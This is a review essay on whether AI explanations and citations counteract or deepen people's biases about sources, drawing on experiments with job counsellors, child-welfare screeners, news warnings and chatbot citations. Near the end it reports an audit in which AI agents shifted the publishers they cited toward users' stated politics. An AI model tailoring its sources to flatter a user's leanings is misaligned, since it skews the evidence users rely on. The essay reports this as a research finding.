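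The last task was to price an apartment without help in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany whose housing market differs greatly from Frankfurt's or Cologne's. Experts who had never seen explanations priced the apartment at about €4,750 to €5,150 in a district with few Green voters, and €4,600 to €5,250 in one with many. Those who had seen explanations averaged €3,140 and €6,092. Their difference of nearly €3,000 was more than twice the roughly €1,265 indicated by the SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne, and the model had never been trained on data from Chemnitz. This suggests that people can absorb an explanation and forget where its data came from, though the size of the effect is uncertain because only about 25 experts contributed to each average.

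Bauer and colleagues worry that this could deepen disagreements inside an organisation. Suppose some recruiters believe that women are less productive, and a hiring system occasionally lists being female as evidence against an applicant. Those recruiters will take it as confirmation and their colleagues will mostly ignore it, so the two groups will disagree more. This is an extrapolation, since neither experiment involved hiring.

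### Degrees and unemployment

The evidence from real decisions comes from *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment with counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union. The counsellors used a model that predicted whether a newly registered job-seeker would still be out of work a year later. The model was built with XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Counsellors saw a score and a rating of low, medium or high risk, and could keep or change the rating. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020, and the researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed.

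Three job centres, with 79 counsellors, also received explanations, while three others, with 77 counsellors, did not. For a high-risk rating, the explanation listed the six features that most raised the predicted risk, according to SHAP.

Wan and colleagues looked for disagreements between counsellors and the model at the centres without explanations. They used a form of regression that keeps only the strongest predictors, once to find which features went with the model's high-risk ratings and once to find which features led counsellors to change a rating. Other things being equal, the model rated college graduates as a higher risk, whereas counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings. The researchers inferred a single shared belief about degrees from what the counsellors did, without asking them what they believed.

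They then examined 5,728 high-risk ratings. For each one they knew whether college education was on the explanation's list, or would have been if the centre had received explanations. The regressions imply these effects of showing an explanation on the accuracy of the final rating, in percentage points:

| | College education not on the list | College education on the list |
|---|---|---|
| All high-risk ratings | −3.5 | −13.9 |
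| Counsellor kept the rating | −2.4 | −7.3 |
| Counsellor changed the rating | +2.3 | −19.2 |

Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation included the feature they disagreed with the model about, and most of the loss came from cases in which they overruled it. Wan and colleagues attribute this to attention. A counsellor who sees a degree listed as a reason for high risk focuses on that disagreement, gives the degree too much importance and neglects the rest of the person's record, such as age or how the last job ended.

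The counsellors' belief may have been partly right. At the centres without explanations, when counsellors changed a high rating, the result was 43 points less likely to be correct than when they kept it. The gap was only 16 points where an explanation would have listed college education, so counsellors were apparently overruling the model more successfully in those cases. When explanations showed them what they were disagreeing about, that gap rose to about 28 points.

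### Was it attention?

Attention is a plausible explanation, but nobody measured where the counsellors looked or what they thought about, and several other things could have produced the same figures.

The centres may have differed to begin with. There are only 20 ways to divide six centres into two groups of three, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in 20, or one in ten if a difference in either direction counts. The very small p-values in the paper come from treating thousands of ratings as separate pieces of evidence. If graduates found work more easily near some centres than near others, a difference in local job markets could be mistaken for an effect of the explanations. This is more of a concern because the pandemic began halfway through the experiment.

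Wan and colleagues addressed centre differences in an earlier analysis of the same experiment. They found that explanations raised counsellors' confidence more when more of the features in them were ones that strongly influenced the counsellors' own ratings. Differences between centres could explain this only if they followed the same pattern. But this argument is about confidence, and the centres could still have differed in how well they judged graduates.

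Counsellors could also have adjusted the score themselves. A counsellor who thinks that a degree is no handicap, and reads that it helped raise the score, may conclude that the score is too high and lower the rating. Being wrong about degrees would be enough to make her decisions worse, even if she neglected nothing else.

The confidence ratings count slightly against this. A counsellor who had just found what she took to be an error ought to feel surer about correcting it. When college education wasn't on the list, counsellors who changed a rating were about 0.1 points more confident with an explanation than without. When it was on the list, they were about 0.06 points less confident. Those who kept the rating were 0.17 points more confident. Counsellors seem to have changed ratings more out of unease than because they had calculated a correction, although all of these differences are small.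 The explanations may also have affected which ratings counsellors changed, so the ratings they changed with explanations may have been harder cases than the ones they changed without. The overall loss of accuracy is the safer result because it doesn't depend on separating changed ratings from kept ones.

Eye tracking supports part of the account. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants who saw explanations looked more at them and less at the shift plan they were meant to decide on. They seem to have relied on the explanation instead of checking the plan. Yet they accepted the AI's recommendations about as often as before and were no more confident. So an explanation can draw attention away from the evidence without changing people's decisions, at least when it contains nothing they particularly object to.

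The investment game suggests a revision. Investors agreed with the explanation about competitiveness, the feature that drew too much attention, but still gave it so much weight that they overruled correct predictions, so conflict between the explanation and people's beliefs isn't necessary. In both experiments, people who saw an input displayed as important seem to have given it more weight in the direction they already believed, with investors judging competitive borrowers more harshly and counsellors judging graduates more favourably. This interpretation fits both sets of results, but it was made after seeing them. A proper test would leave the disputed feature off the list for a random half of the cases and track what the counsellors looked at.

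### Agreement as a reason for trust

People often judge an explained prediction by whether they agree with it. Zytek and colleagues tested their tool with 13 child-welfare screeners and asked them after each case what had made them trust the model more or less. Of the 41 reasons for trusting it, 13 were that the score or the explanation agreed with the screener's intuition. Other reasons included particular risk factors and having more information. Of the 12 reasons for distrust, three were that the score disagreed with the screener's intuition and three were that the model had missed something important.

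Some objections were about relevance. One screener thought the explanation gave too little weight to the present danger, because "young, vulnerable children being left alone" remained a concern whatever the family's history. Another couldn't imagine why missing birth dates for two parents should count as protective.

The screeners had behaved similarly in an earlier session, when they saw a score without any explanation. They tended to disregard the score if it differed from their own judgment. When asked whether a score had made them reconsider, one team said they were only surprised it was so low. However, another team went back to the family's history to see why a score was so high.

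It is reasonable to trust a model more when it agrees with you, since two opinions that match are more likely to be right than two that don't. But people who heed a score only when they agree with it can't use it to correct their mistakes. It is unknown whether this happened to the screeners, because Zytek and colleagues paired real accounts of suspected abuse with artificial data about the families, so the decisions could not be checked against right answers. The mismatch may even have caused some of the distrust, because screeners complained of confusing information in two answers, one of which mentioned discrepancies between the referral and the tool. The study also had no group that used the tool without explanations.

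The earlier analysis of the employment counsellors' confidence, reported in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), found something similar. Showing an explanation raised confidence by 0.28 points more, on the five-point scale, when it contained at least four of the features counsellors relied on most than when it contained none. Compared with explanations containing up to two such features, the difference was only 0.03. The researchers identified these features from ratings that the counsellors gave after seeing the model's own, and several, including age and receipt of a social integration subsidy, were also among the model's strongest. The apparent agreement with the counsellors' beliefs may therefore partly reflect the model's influence on their ratings.

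Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, timed 23 clinicians as they decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. For the first five patients, the clinicians saw a model's recommendation and score, and for the next five they also saw which features had contributed. Clinicians who agreed with the model took a median of 38 seconds with the explanation and 48 without. Those who disagreed took 84 seconds with it and 61 without, though that difference could be due to chance. Wysocki and colleagues see a risk that explanations increase confirmation bias by reassuring people who already agree. But the clinicians always saw the explained cases second, after some practice, and a quick decision isn't necessarily biased.

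People can favor AI advice that matches their own judgment even when it comes without an explanation. In an experiment described in *What's the Difference?* (2026), mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a recommendation that they thought came from an AI. They trusted it more, and were more likely to accept it, if it matched their diagnosis. A study of explanations therefore has to show that they strengthen this tendency. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) looked for such an effect and found little sign of one. People who saw explanations with conflicting parts could have seized on whichever part suited them, which should have made them especially unwilling to change their first decision. They did mostly stick to it, but so did people who saw other kinds of explanation.

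### When explanations change minds

People sometimes abandon their first answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether students in Portugal would finish their degrees or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants looked at the data, made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw no explanation. The rest saw how much each fact about the student had mattered to the AI's suggestion, shown as coloured highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or written text.

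When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9 per cent of the time. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlighting made no clear difference, though it gave the same kind of information. The text and bar-chart groups took part in a later round of the study with a different AI, so the explanations may not be the only reason their results differed.

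Changing people's minds is useful only when the AI is right and they are wrong. Participants switched in 48 per cent of such cases, but also in 34 per cent of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Among those with no experience of AI, written explanations got 76.7 per cent to switch when the AI was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong. These participants had stopped relying on their first impression, but they couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one.

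Most participants paid little attention to explanations that agreed with them. They spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI had made the same choice as they had. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87 per cent of readers missed it. Everyone who saw that explanation had already given the answer that the AI suggested. This complicates the idea that people absorb explanations that confirm their beliefs, because these participants had hardly read them and may have needed only to see that the AI agreed.

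Spillner and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Bauer and colleagues, because people can change an answer without changing a belief. The investors gave agreeableness less weight while the bars were on the screen, then relied on it more again afterwards. A caseworker could likewise accept a high score because of its explanation and send an investigator without changing her opinion of neighbours who ring the hotline.

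The content of an explanation also matters. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people judged news articles for bias with help from a language model, and its explanations were more persuasive when they pointed to explicit evidence in the article. The explanations often reinforced what people thought, but they also helped people reconsider their first judgments, especially when an article seemed neutral. Like the arrows on the X-rays, explanations that point to evidence let readers check it for themselves. Readers may not check carefully, though, because their confidence rose even when the model's answer differed from the reference answer.

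### When people dispute the source

The fictional caseworker disputes the neighbour's honesty, whereas the employment counsellors disputed the relevance of a degree. If Wan and colleagues are right about attention, this difference may not help her. If she sees only the score of 0.42, she may not think about the neighbour at all. An explanation puts his report on its own line in a list of only three items. This makes it harder for her to overlook that the score depends partly on someone she distrusts, but gives her no reason to distrust him less.

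An explanation could then widen the source gap. If the earlier figures applied to caseworkers, 70 per cent would follow a score that depends on a police officer's report and 50 per cent would follow one that depends on a neighbour's. Naming the source might reassure those who already trust the police and make those who distrust neighbours more sceptical, changing the figures to 75 and 40. The gap would grow from 20 points to 35, an offset of −15. These numbers are invented, but the experiments don't rule them out.

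To find out, researchers would have to run the four-group experiment described earlier, attributing the same report to either a police officer or a neighbour. They would then have to ask the caseworkers how they would have decided if the report were known to be true.

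## News outlets and cited documents as sources

Headlines are easier to experiment with than child welfare files because researchers can remove the outlet's name and leave the rest of the story unchanged. In *Trust It or Not*, Seo, Xiong and Lee (2019) ran two online experiments with political headlines formatted as Facebook posts, and they removed the outlets' names in the second experiment. Both experiments used the same 24 headlines, half from stories that fact-checkers had found to be false and half from real stories by outlets such as Reuters and HuffPost. Participants first judged the accuracy of eight headlines, four false and four real. Everyone outside the control group saw a warning beneath the false ones.

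The first experiment, with 552 people in July 2018, compared three warnings that a story was disputed. One attributed the dispute to Snopes and PolitiFact, two fact-checking websites, another to a machine-learning algorithm, and the third to a machine-learning algorithm described as 97 per cent accurate. In the second experiment, with 624 new participants that October, Seo and colleagues replaced the 97 per cent warning with one that included an explanation in the form of a bar graph. Its three bars showed the reliability of the source, the truthfulness of the content and the truthfulness of the picture or video. There was no real algorithm, so the researchers made up the lengths of the bars.

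They measured how well people told false headlines from real ones with d′, a score from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of false headlines flagged) − z(share of real headlines flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Someone who flags false and real headlines equally often scores 0, while someone who flags 84 per cent of the false ones and 16 per cent of the real ones scores about 2.

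| Outlet's name | Warning | False headlines judged inaccurate (%) | Real headlines judged accurate (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | None | 72.6 | 39.7 | 1.17 |
| Shown | Fact-checkers | 79.2 | 45.1 | 1.37 |
| Shown | Algorithm | 71.7 | 38.4 | 1.12 |
| Shown | Algorithm, 97% accurate | 74.5 | 39.7 | 1.34 |
| Removed | None | 70.1 | 44.8 | 1.20 |
| Removed | Fact-checkers | 73.9 | 42.5 | 1.33 |
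| Removed | Algorithm | 73.8 | 39.8 | 1.26 |
| Removed | Algorithm, with graph | 78.3 | 43.0 | 1.41 |

(The figures for real headlines are low mainly because people answered "unsure" more than a third of the time.)

### What the outlets' names did

When participants could see the outlets' names, only the fact-checkers' warning clearly helped, raising the average share of correct judgments from 56.2 to 62 per cent (p = 0.015). When the names were removed, only the graph clearly helped. People who can see an outlet's name may rely on it and ignore the AI's explanation. In the first experiment, 59.2 per cent of participants chose the source as the biggest influence on their judgments.

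Seo and colleagues did not test the graph on headlines that named an outlet, so we don't know whether it would have failed there. They tested two warnings in both experiments, and neither result fits the idea that outlet names crowd out warnings. The plain algorithm warning made no clear difference in either experiment. The fact-checkers' warning worked better when people could see the outlets' names, whereas crowding out predicts that it would work worse.

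People also did no worse without the source names. In the control groups, d′ was 1.17 with the names and 1.20 without them. If participants relied on the source as much as they said, they found something just as useful when it was missing, perhaps how outlandish some of the false stories were.

The warnings also differ less than they appear to. Compared with no warning, d′ was 0.20 higher with the fact-checkers' warning on named outlets, 0.17 higher with the 97 per cent figure, and 0.21 higher with the graph on unnamed outlets. Only the last increase is statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.048). The fact-checkers' warning raised the share of correct judgments by about six percentage points in the first experiment and about one in the second. A rough calculation from the published tests suggests that this drop could be due to chance.

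The experiments differed in their participants as well as in the outlets' names. The second group, tested three months later, was much less trusting. The share of people who trusted the plain algorithm warning "a great deal" or "a lot" fell from 25 to 7.5 per cent, although its wording was exactly the same. The second group may simply have been more sceptical, or the outlets' names may have increased trust, since people who can see that the warnings appear on stories from YourNewsWire and never on those from Reuters have some evidence that the warnings are sound. In the second experiment, 11.9 per cent of people trusted the graph warning this much and 30.6 per cent trusted the fact-checkers' warning, although the graph warning was the one that clearly helped.

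The graph also restored some of the source information that the researchers had removed, because its first bar rated the source. People who saw it may have done better because they learned that the source was poor, without thinking about the algorithm. A graph without that bar would have been a better test.

Neither experiment measures a source bias, so they give indirect evidence on whether explanations offset one. The false stories came from low-quality outlets and the real stories from established ones, so people who trusted Reuters more were right to do so.

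### Explanations beside named outlets

*Reliability Matters* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) later tested bar charts under headlines that did show their sources. Across three experiments, 2,692 people rated 24 stories about COVID-19 from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Every group saw a warning that an AI system disputed the false stories, and some also saw bars for the credibility of the content, the source and the readers' comments. This design isolates the effect of adding an explanation to a warning. The 2019 experiments had not shown such an effect, since the graph's benefit was evident only in comparison with no warning.

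In the first of the new experiments, with 710 people, the bars made no clear difference to ratings of the false stories. But people who had seen the bars gave lower ratings to the real stories, which had neither bars nor warnings. Seo and colleagues suggest that the bars may have prompted participants to think about where stories came from. Two of the real stories came from CNN, which some people regard as a source of fake news, and participants who distrusted CNN may have concluded that the AI had failed to flag a false story.

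If so, the explanation triggered a source bias, much as a line naming the neighbour might trigger the caseworker's. But the evidence is thin. In the second experiment, with 1,014 people, real stories averaged 5.41 with similar bars and 5.48 without, a difference that could be due to chance. A proper test would compare the CNN stories with the others, among people who trust CNN and people who don't.

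The researchers also rotated which of the three bars was long. In the first experiment, false stories averaged 3.51 when the source had the most favourable bar, 3.59 when the content did and 3.48 when the comments did. These differences could also be due to chance. People did not find a story noticeably more believable when the AI's explanation favoured its source than when it favoured the content or comments.

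Presentation mattered more. When the second experiment replaced the blue credibility bars with red bars showing falsity, the average rating of false stories fell to 2.89, compared with 3.17 for the warning alone. In the third experiment, participants read that the AI was probably reliable for half of the stories and probably unreliable for the rest. Real stories received an average rating of 5.68 when the AI was supposedly reliable and 5.35 when it was supposedly unreliable. This makes sense because the absence of a warning is better evidence that a story is true if the AI rarely misses false ones.

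In all three experiments, people trusted the AI less when its predictions came with explanations, by about 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 7-point scale.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) tested other kinds of explanation on 406 crowdworkers and journalists. Some saw only an AI's rating of how truthful a news article was. Others also saw either highlighted passages and a readability score, or a written reason. Participants found the explanations useful but didn't consistently become more accurate. With written reasons, median accuracy was higher, but accuracy also varied more between participants. Every version displayed the article's source, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations changed how much the source influenced people's judgments.

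### Explaining where a warning comes from

Epstein and colleagues explained how a system produced its warnings, whereas the bar charts gave reasons for disputing a particular story. In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021), they asked 1,473 people how likely they would be to share various stories. The warnings supposedly came from a system that combined AI with crowd ratings. Some participants saw only the warnings, and others also read how the system worked.

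The warning made people better at choosing true stories over false ones to share, both with and without the explanation. The explanation seemed to add a little to this effect, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. People trusted the warnings about equally in both cases.

The explanation helped conservative participants more than liberal ones. Seo and colleagues cite earlier research in which warning labels worked better on liberals, so such an explanation could narrow that difference. For instance, people who suspect professional fact-checkers of political bias might be reassured to learn that ordinary people's ratings contributed to a warning.

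The explanation also helped older and less educated participants more, so it may have worked best on people who found the warnings hardest to understand, whatever they thought of the source. If the explanation's average benefit is uncertain, differences in that benefit between groups are even more uncertain. Epstein and colleagues did not vary who supposedly ran the system, as a test of source bias would require.

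### Explanations that name friends

Long before chatbots cited newspapers, websites explained recommendations by naming people. For example, Facebook would suggest a page and add that a friend liked it. *Do Social Explanations Work?* (Sharma and Cosley, 2013) tested such explanations on 237 students and staff at a university. Participants saw unfamiliar musicians, each with a name, a picture and one of five explanations, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to check each musician out. At least three days later, 175 of the participants came back, listened to songs by some of the same musicians, and rated those musicians.

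| Explanation | Likelihood of checking out | Rating after listening |
|---|---|---|
| Number of friends who like the musician | 2.12 | 4.14 |
| Name of a random friend | 2.08 | 4.57 |
| Number of all Facebook users who do | 2.36 | 4.86 |
| Name of a close friend | 2.52 | 4.57 |
| Name of a close friend, and number of friends | 2.71 | 4.63 |

A close friend's name with the number of friends made people somewhat keener than a random friend's name (p = 0.002). After listening, however, they liked the two sets of musicians about equally. Close friends seem to have been no better a guide to what people would enjoy, so the extra trust in them looks like a source bias. (It isn't certain. The second part had far fewer ratings, and by a rough calculation, the true difference in enjoyment could be as large as the 0.63-point difference in the first column.)

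Participants' comments suggest that a name could also count against a musician. One person who saw the name of a friend with different tastes "immediately ruled the artist out which may be an incorrect judgment". Another was certain they would not look up anyone who looked like a rapper and was recommended by a younger boy from school "who thinks he is cool".

These explanations contained little besides the source, so they could bias people but gave them no way to correct the bias. The boy's name didn't help people judge the music. Every group also saw an explanation, so Sharma and Cosley could compare one name with another but couldn't measure whether an explanation offset any bias. The most and least persuasive explanations differed by only about a fifth of the spread in people's ratings, and most ratings were near zero whatever the explanation.

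### Documents behind an AI's answer

Unlike a friend's name, a cited document gives the reader something to check. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with such documents when they don't know who wrote them. The 208 participants, all native English speakers, came from six countries. Each considered eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it takes to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open the two documents the model had used, and then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research.

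One group got a written explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the documents' sources so that participants' opinions of particular publishers wouldn't affect the results. They also told participants to consider all the evidence reasonably reliable.

The explanations made no clear difference to how often people relied on the AI. Across all three groups, participants used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was correct and 36 per cent when it was wrong. All but three participants opened at least one document, and participants said they had used the documents in 68 per cent of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen.

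People still judged the sources when the names were left out. Some complained that without names they "found it difficult to fully trust" the evidence. Others guessed a source's quality from the document's format and language, and most often from whether it contained statistics. Statistics are a poor sign of quality because anyone can put them in a false report. These participants may have replaced a bias about publishers with one about style. But the evidence for this comes from written comments, and Warren and colleagues didn't vary how many statistics the documents contained.

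Without an explanation, 83 per cent of participants opened every document, but only 55 to 57 per cent did with either kind of explanation. This could complicate an experiment on source bias if the publisher's name appeared only inside the document, because fewer people would see the name when they were given an explanation. The gap between trusted and distrusted publishers would shrink for that reason, but it would look as if the explanation had offset the bias.

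Links can influence people who never open them, because they usually show the publisher's name. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants opened at least one of an AI's sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time, yet relied less on its wrong answers when it listed sources. Warren and colleagues suspect that the sources' good reputation contributed more to this effect than the content of the pages.

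In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied systems that search for documents and have a language model write an answer from them. They showed 21 crowdworkers pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again. The study included 300 of these comparisons, 100 for each of three kinds of explanation. Source attribution listed the supporting passages below the answer, factual grounding linked each statement to a passage, and information coverage showed whether the answer left out important aspects of the topic.

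Workers preferred the better answer in 84 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. Grounding led workers to switch from the worse answer to the better one 27 times, source attribution 23 times and coverage 19 times. Łajewska and Balog still describe source attribution as having the strongest positive effect on trust, though only for factual or technical questions. Workers tended to dismiss it on subjective questions, such as which Marvel film is best, and one wrote, "Sources are not needed for subjective questions."

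This contrast is plausible, but it rests on the workers' comments. Łajewska and Balog mostly chose factual questions for source attribution and grounding, and kept opinion questions for coverage, so we can't tell from the counts how source attribution performs on each type. Six workers also supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. The explanations made the choice rather easy, because when the worse answer had no sources, the workers were told on screen that it had "no traceable origin". The researchers did not vary whose sources the answers cited, so the workers were reacting to whether an answer had sources at all.

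### Political leanings and publishers

Citations may matter less when people already have strong political opinions. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers included citations. Participants asked their own questions, and the paper gives the distance to the Moon as an example. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) used questions about abortion, gun laws, immigration and other subjects on which Americans disagree. The researchers had ChatGPT answer as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative, with three citations or none. They analysed the reactions of 66 people who called themselves liberal or conservative.

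On a 7-point scale, people rated the chatbot's performance 0.55 points higher when its answer fitted their politics than when it challenged them, and its morality 0.97 points higher. Citations had no significant effect on either rating and did not significantly narrow these differences. Each person saw only six answers, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

This experiment varied political agreement and citations independently but let ChatGPT choose the publishers. When it answered as a conservative, it may well have cited conservative publishers, which would have given a liberal reader two reasons for suspicion, the answer's politics and its sources. The researchers suggest that citations may have no effect on a reader who doesn't value the source cited, and they leave to future work whether trust in citations depends on the publisher.

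In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) presented the same news to 2,011 Americans under the name of Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or an invented outlet called "AI News", and also varied whether the author was a person or an AI. This separates the effect of the publisher from that of the content, as a test of source bias must. But the outlets appeared as publishers of the news, not as sources for an AI's answer, and the experiment didn't include AI explanations.

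*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) kept the publisher the same and changed the wording of its headlines. In the first study, conservatives read ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal outlet that conservatives tend to distrust. Some headlines were unchanged, while in others a language model had replaced emotional and moralising words. Participants rated how trustworthy each headline was and how willing they were to consider its point of view. The paper concludes that rewording by a language model can make people more receptive to the other side's news. But conservatives may prefer the calmer wording without thinking any better of MSNBC. To separate the effect of the outlet's name from that of the wording, a study would also have to show the same headlines under a conservative outlet's name.

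Political differences also affect how people respond to ratings of the news. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed 1,000 people political headlines with a credibility rating from ChatGPT, one from Ground News (a company that rates news outlets), or no rating. Despite the paper's title, Ground News had the largest average effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were, with ChatGPT close behind. But Ground News was significantly less persuasive to conservatives than to liberals and moderates. Hoq and colleagues think feedback from an AI may avoid this political divide. If so, replacing Ground News with ChatGPT would narrow the gap between conservatives and the other groups without explaining anything or changing what conservatives think of Ground News.

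*Where Information Comes From*, by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), gives similar results from interviews with chatbot users in the United States and India. Many interviewees viewed the news media negatively, and the Americans' complaints differed broadly by party. The same people were forgiving of chatbots and patiently corrected their mistakes. When a chatbot cites a newspaper, such a reader may accept a claim she would have rejected from the newspaper itself, or she may distrust the answer because it names the newspaper. Researchers can't tell which happened by asking only how much she trusts the answer.

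None of these experiments varied both the publisher named as the source of an AI's answer and the explanation that came with it, so there is no direct evidence on whether an explanation can lead a conservative to judge evidence from MSNBC fairly, or a liberal to do the same with evidence from Fox News.

AI agents have begun to choose publishers that suit the user. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, an audit from November 2026, gave agents a pool of articles to cite and varied what they knew about the user. The publishers they cited changed with the user's stated preferences, and shifted to the right when the user was a Republican or distrusted the media. The audit scored each answer from −1, if its first three citations all leaned left, to +1, if they all leaned right. In one version of the analysis, a Republican identity raised the score by 0.125 (95 per cent interval 0.081 to 0.166). If every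 answer had three citations, that would be equivalent to replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. A Democratic identity lowered the score by 0.035, which could be due to chance.

Traditional search engines seem to have done less of this. Earlier audits reviewed in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that Google tended to show more left-leaning sources, fairly consistently across users with different politics.

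A Republican who gets more citations from publishers he likes may trust the agent's answers more without changing his opinion of other publishers. He has fewer occasions to decide whether to believe those other publishers. An experiment that let the agent choose its citations could therefore find high trust among both Republicans and Democrats and miss the source bias.

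## Whether explanations that ignore the source fail their users

The fictional caseworker can read that the neighbour's report added 0.09 to the family's score and still have no help in deciding whether to believe the neighbour. A critic could turn that complaint into a general argument against explanations of this kind:

1. Stakeholders trust some sources more than others for reasons unrelated to quality.
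2. Common explanation methods provide no information about how reliable a source is.
3. People's uptake of a prediction depends on how much they trust its source.
4. So these explanations leave a source bias in place or make it worse.
5. An explanation that does so fails the person it is for.

The argument has two weaknesses. An explanation can make a source matter less without mentioning the source's reliability, and leaving a bias uncorrected fails a user only if she needed the explanation for a decision that the bias affects.

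### Trust unrelated to quality

Nahar and colleagues showed people the same comments on the news under different labels, so the quality of the comments can't explain differences in trust between the labels. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified the label they had seen, trust averaged 3.69 for a human author and 2.88 for an AI. Participants' confidence did not differ reliably between labels, so a researcher could not find the bias by asking people how sure they were.

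People's trust in a source therefore doesn't match its reliability at least some of the time. The critic's argument applies only in those cases. If 0.4 is the right rating for the neighbour, an explanation that leaves the caseworker's rating at 0.4 does her no harm. Nobody has checked how many of the real caseworkers' doubts about divorcing parents and young children were mistaken, so nobody knows how often the argument applies in child welfare.

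### What explanation methods leave out

SHAP and LIME are general-purpose tools. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) points out that designers of such methods often assume they should work for any data, any model and any user. A method designed this way does not account for a caseworker's opinion of neighbours as sources, or for the neighbour's track record.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish two questions a rejected loan applicant might ask: why the system denied her credit, and why she isn't creditworthy. Feature attribution answers only the first. The caseworker also wants to know whether the record the system used is true.

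Other explanation formats help users a little more in judging the AI's reliability. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, some participants saw explanations of why the AI was more or less certain, and reported using them to "judge when to trust the system less". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that participants also treated logical fallacies in the AI's explanations as a clue to how reliable its verdict was.

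Adding facts about sources doesn't necessarily help, though. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted academic success from race and gender alone, although grades and class rank were available. The fullest explanation mostly repeated information about the training data. As the uninformative material grew, fewer participants noticed the severe bias in the model's predictions, and fewer thought they needed to know more. Some people trusted the model without good reason even when they had seen only eight predictions and little more than a source label, the fact that computer scientists had made it. Telling the caseworker that the county's records cover thousands of families might likewise reassure her without giving her a good reason to trust the prediction.

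### Whether uptake follows trust

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more also followed it more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they accepted its verdicts. The correlation was 0.26 for using its explanations and −0.29 for using the underlying documents. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

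The sceptics made the least use of the explanations, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that explanations will win them over. But the correlations between trust in the AI and use of explanations and documents are small, accounting for about 7 and 8 per cent of the differences between people. Causation could also run in either direction, because a person who found a mistake in a document would then have trusted the AI less. The correlations are also only indirect evidence about source bias, because they concern trust in the AI, not in whoever wrote the documents.

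Earlier experiments contain clear exceptions. Radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI but followed it about as often, and physicians in the myeloma experiment kept following a model after learning that its training data included no patients like theirs. Trust in the source may matter more when the content alone isn't enough to judge by, since the labels in Nahar and colleagues' experiment affected only the ratings of fallacious comments. If so, the caseworker's trust in the neighbour is especially likely to affect her judgment, because she has only his word.

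### Whether the bias survives the explanation

The argument is weakest where it infers that explanations won't correct the bias if they give no information about reliability. The arrows on the X-rays didn't show either adviser's track record, yet they may have narrowed the gap between Dr. Johnson and the AI by letting physicians check the advice. Feature attribution on written records rarely allows such a check. It may instead draw attention to whatever the reader disputes, as seems to have happened when employment counsellors saw a college degree on the list, though this is only indirect evidence about sources.

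An explanation can also replace the bias with overreliance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on its predictions. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more, so average accuracy did not improve. Explanations this persuasive could close the gap in trust between sources by making people believe all of them.

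### What explanations add on average

If explanations generally led to much better decisions, critics would have to weigh any source bias against a large benefit. The benefit is small. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles in a meta-analysis. The studies used three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, similar cases, and counterfactuals, which describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction. ("Without the neighbour's report, the score would be 0.32" is close to a counterfactual.)

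Haag measured effects as standardised differences: the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the spread of individual scores. Compared with no help, an AI's prediction with an explanation had an effect of 0.52 (95 per cent interval 0.28 to 0.76), so the average person with help does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. Most of the gain came from the prediction. Adding an explanation to the prediction had an effect of 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), which puts the average person with an explanation ahead of about 54 per cent of those given only the prediction.

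| Studies comparing explained with unexplained AI | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
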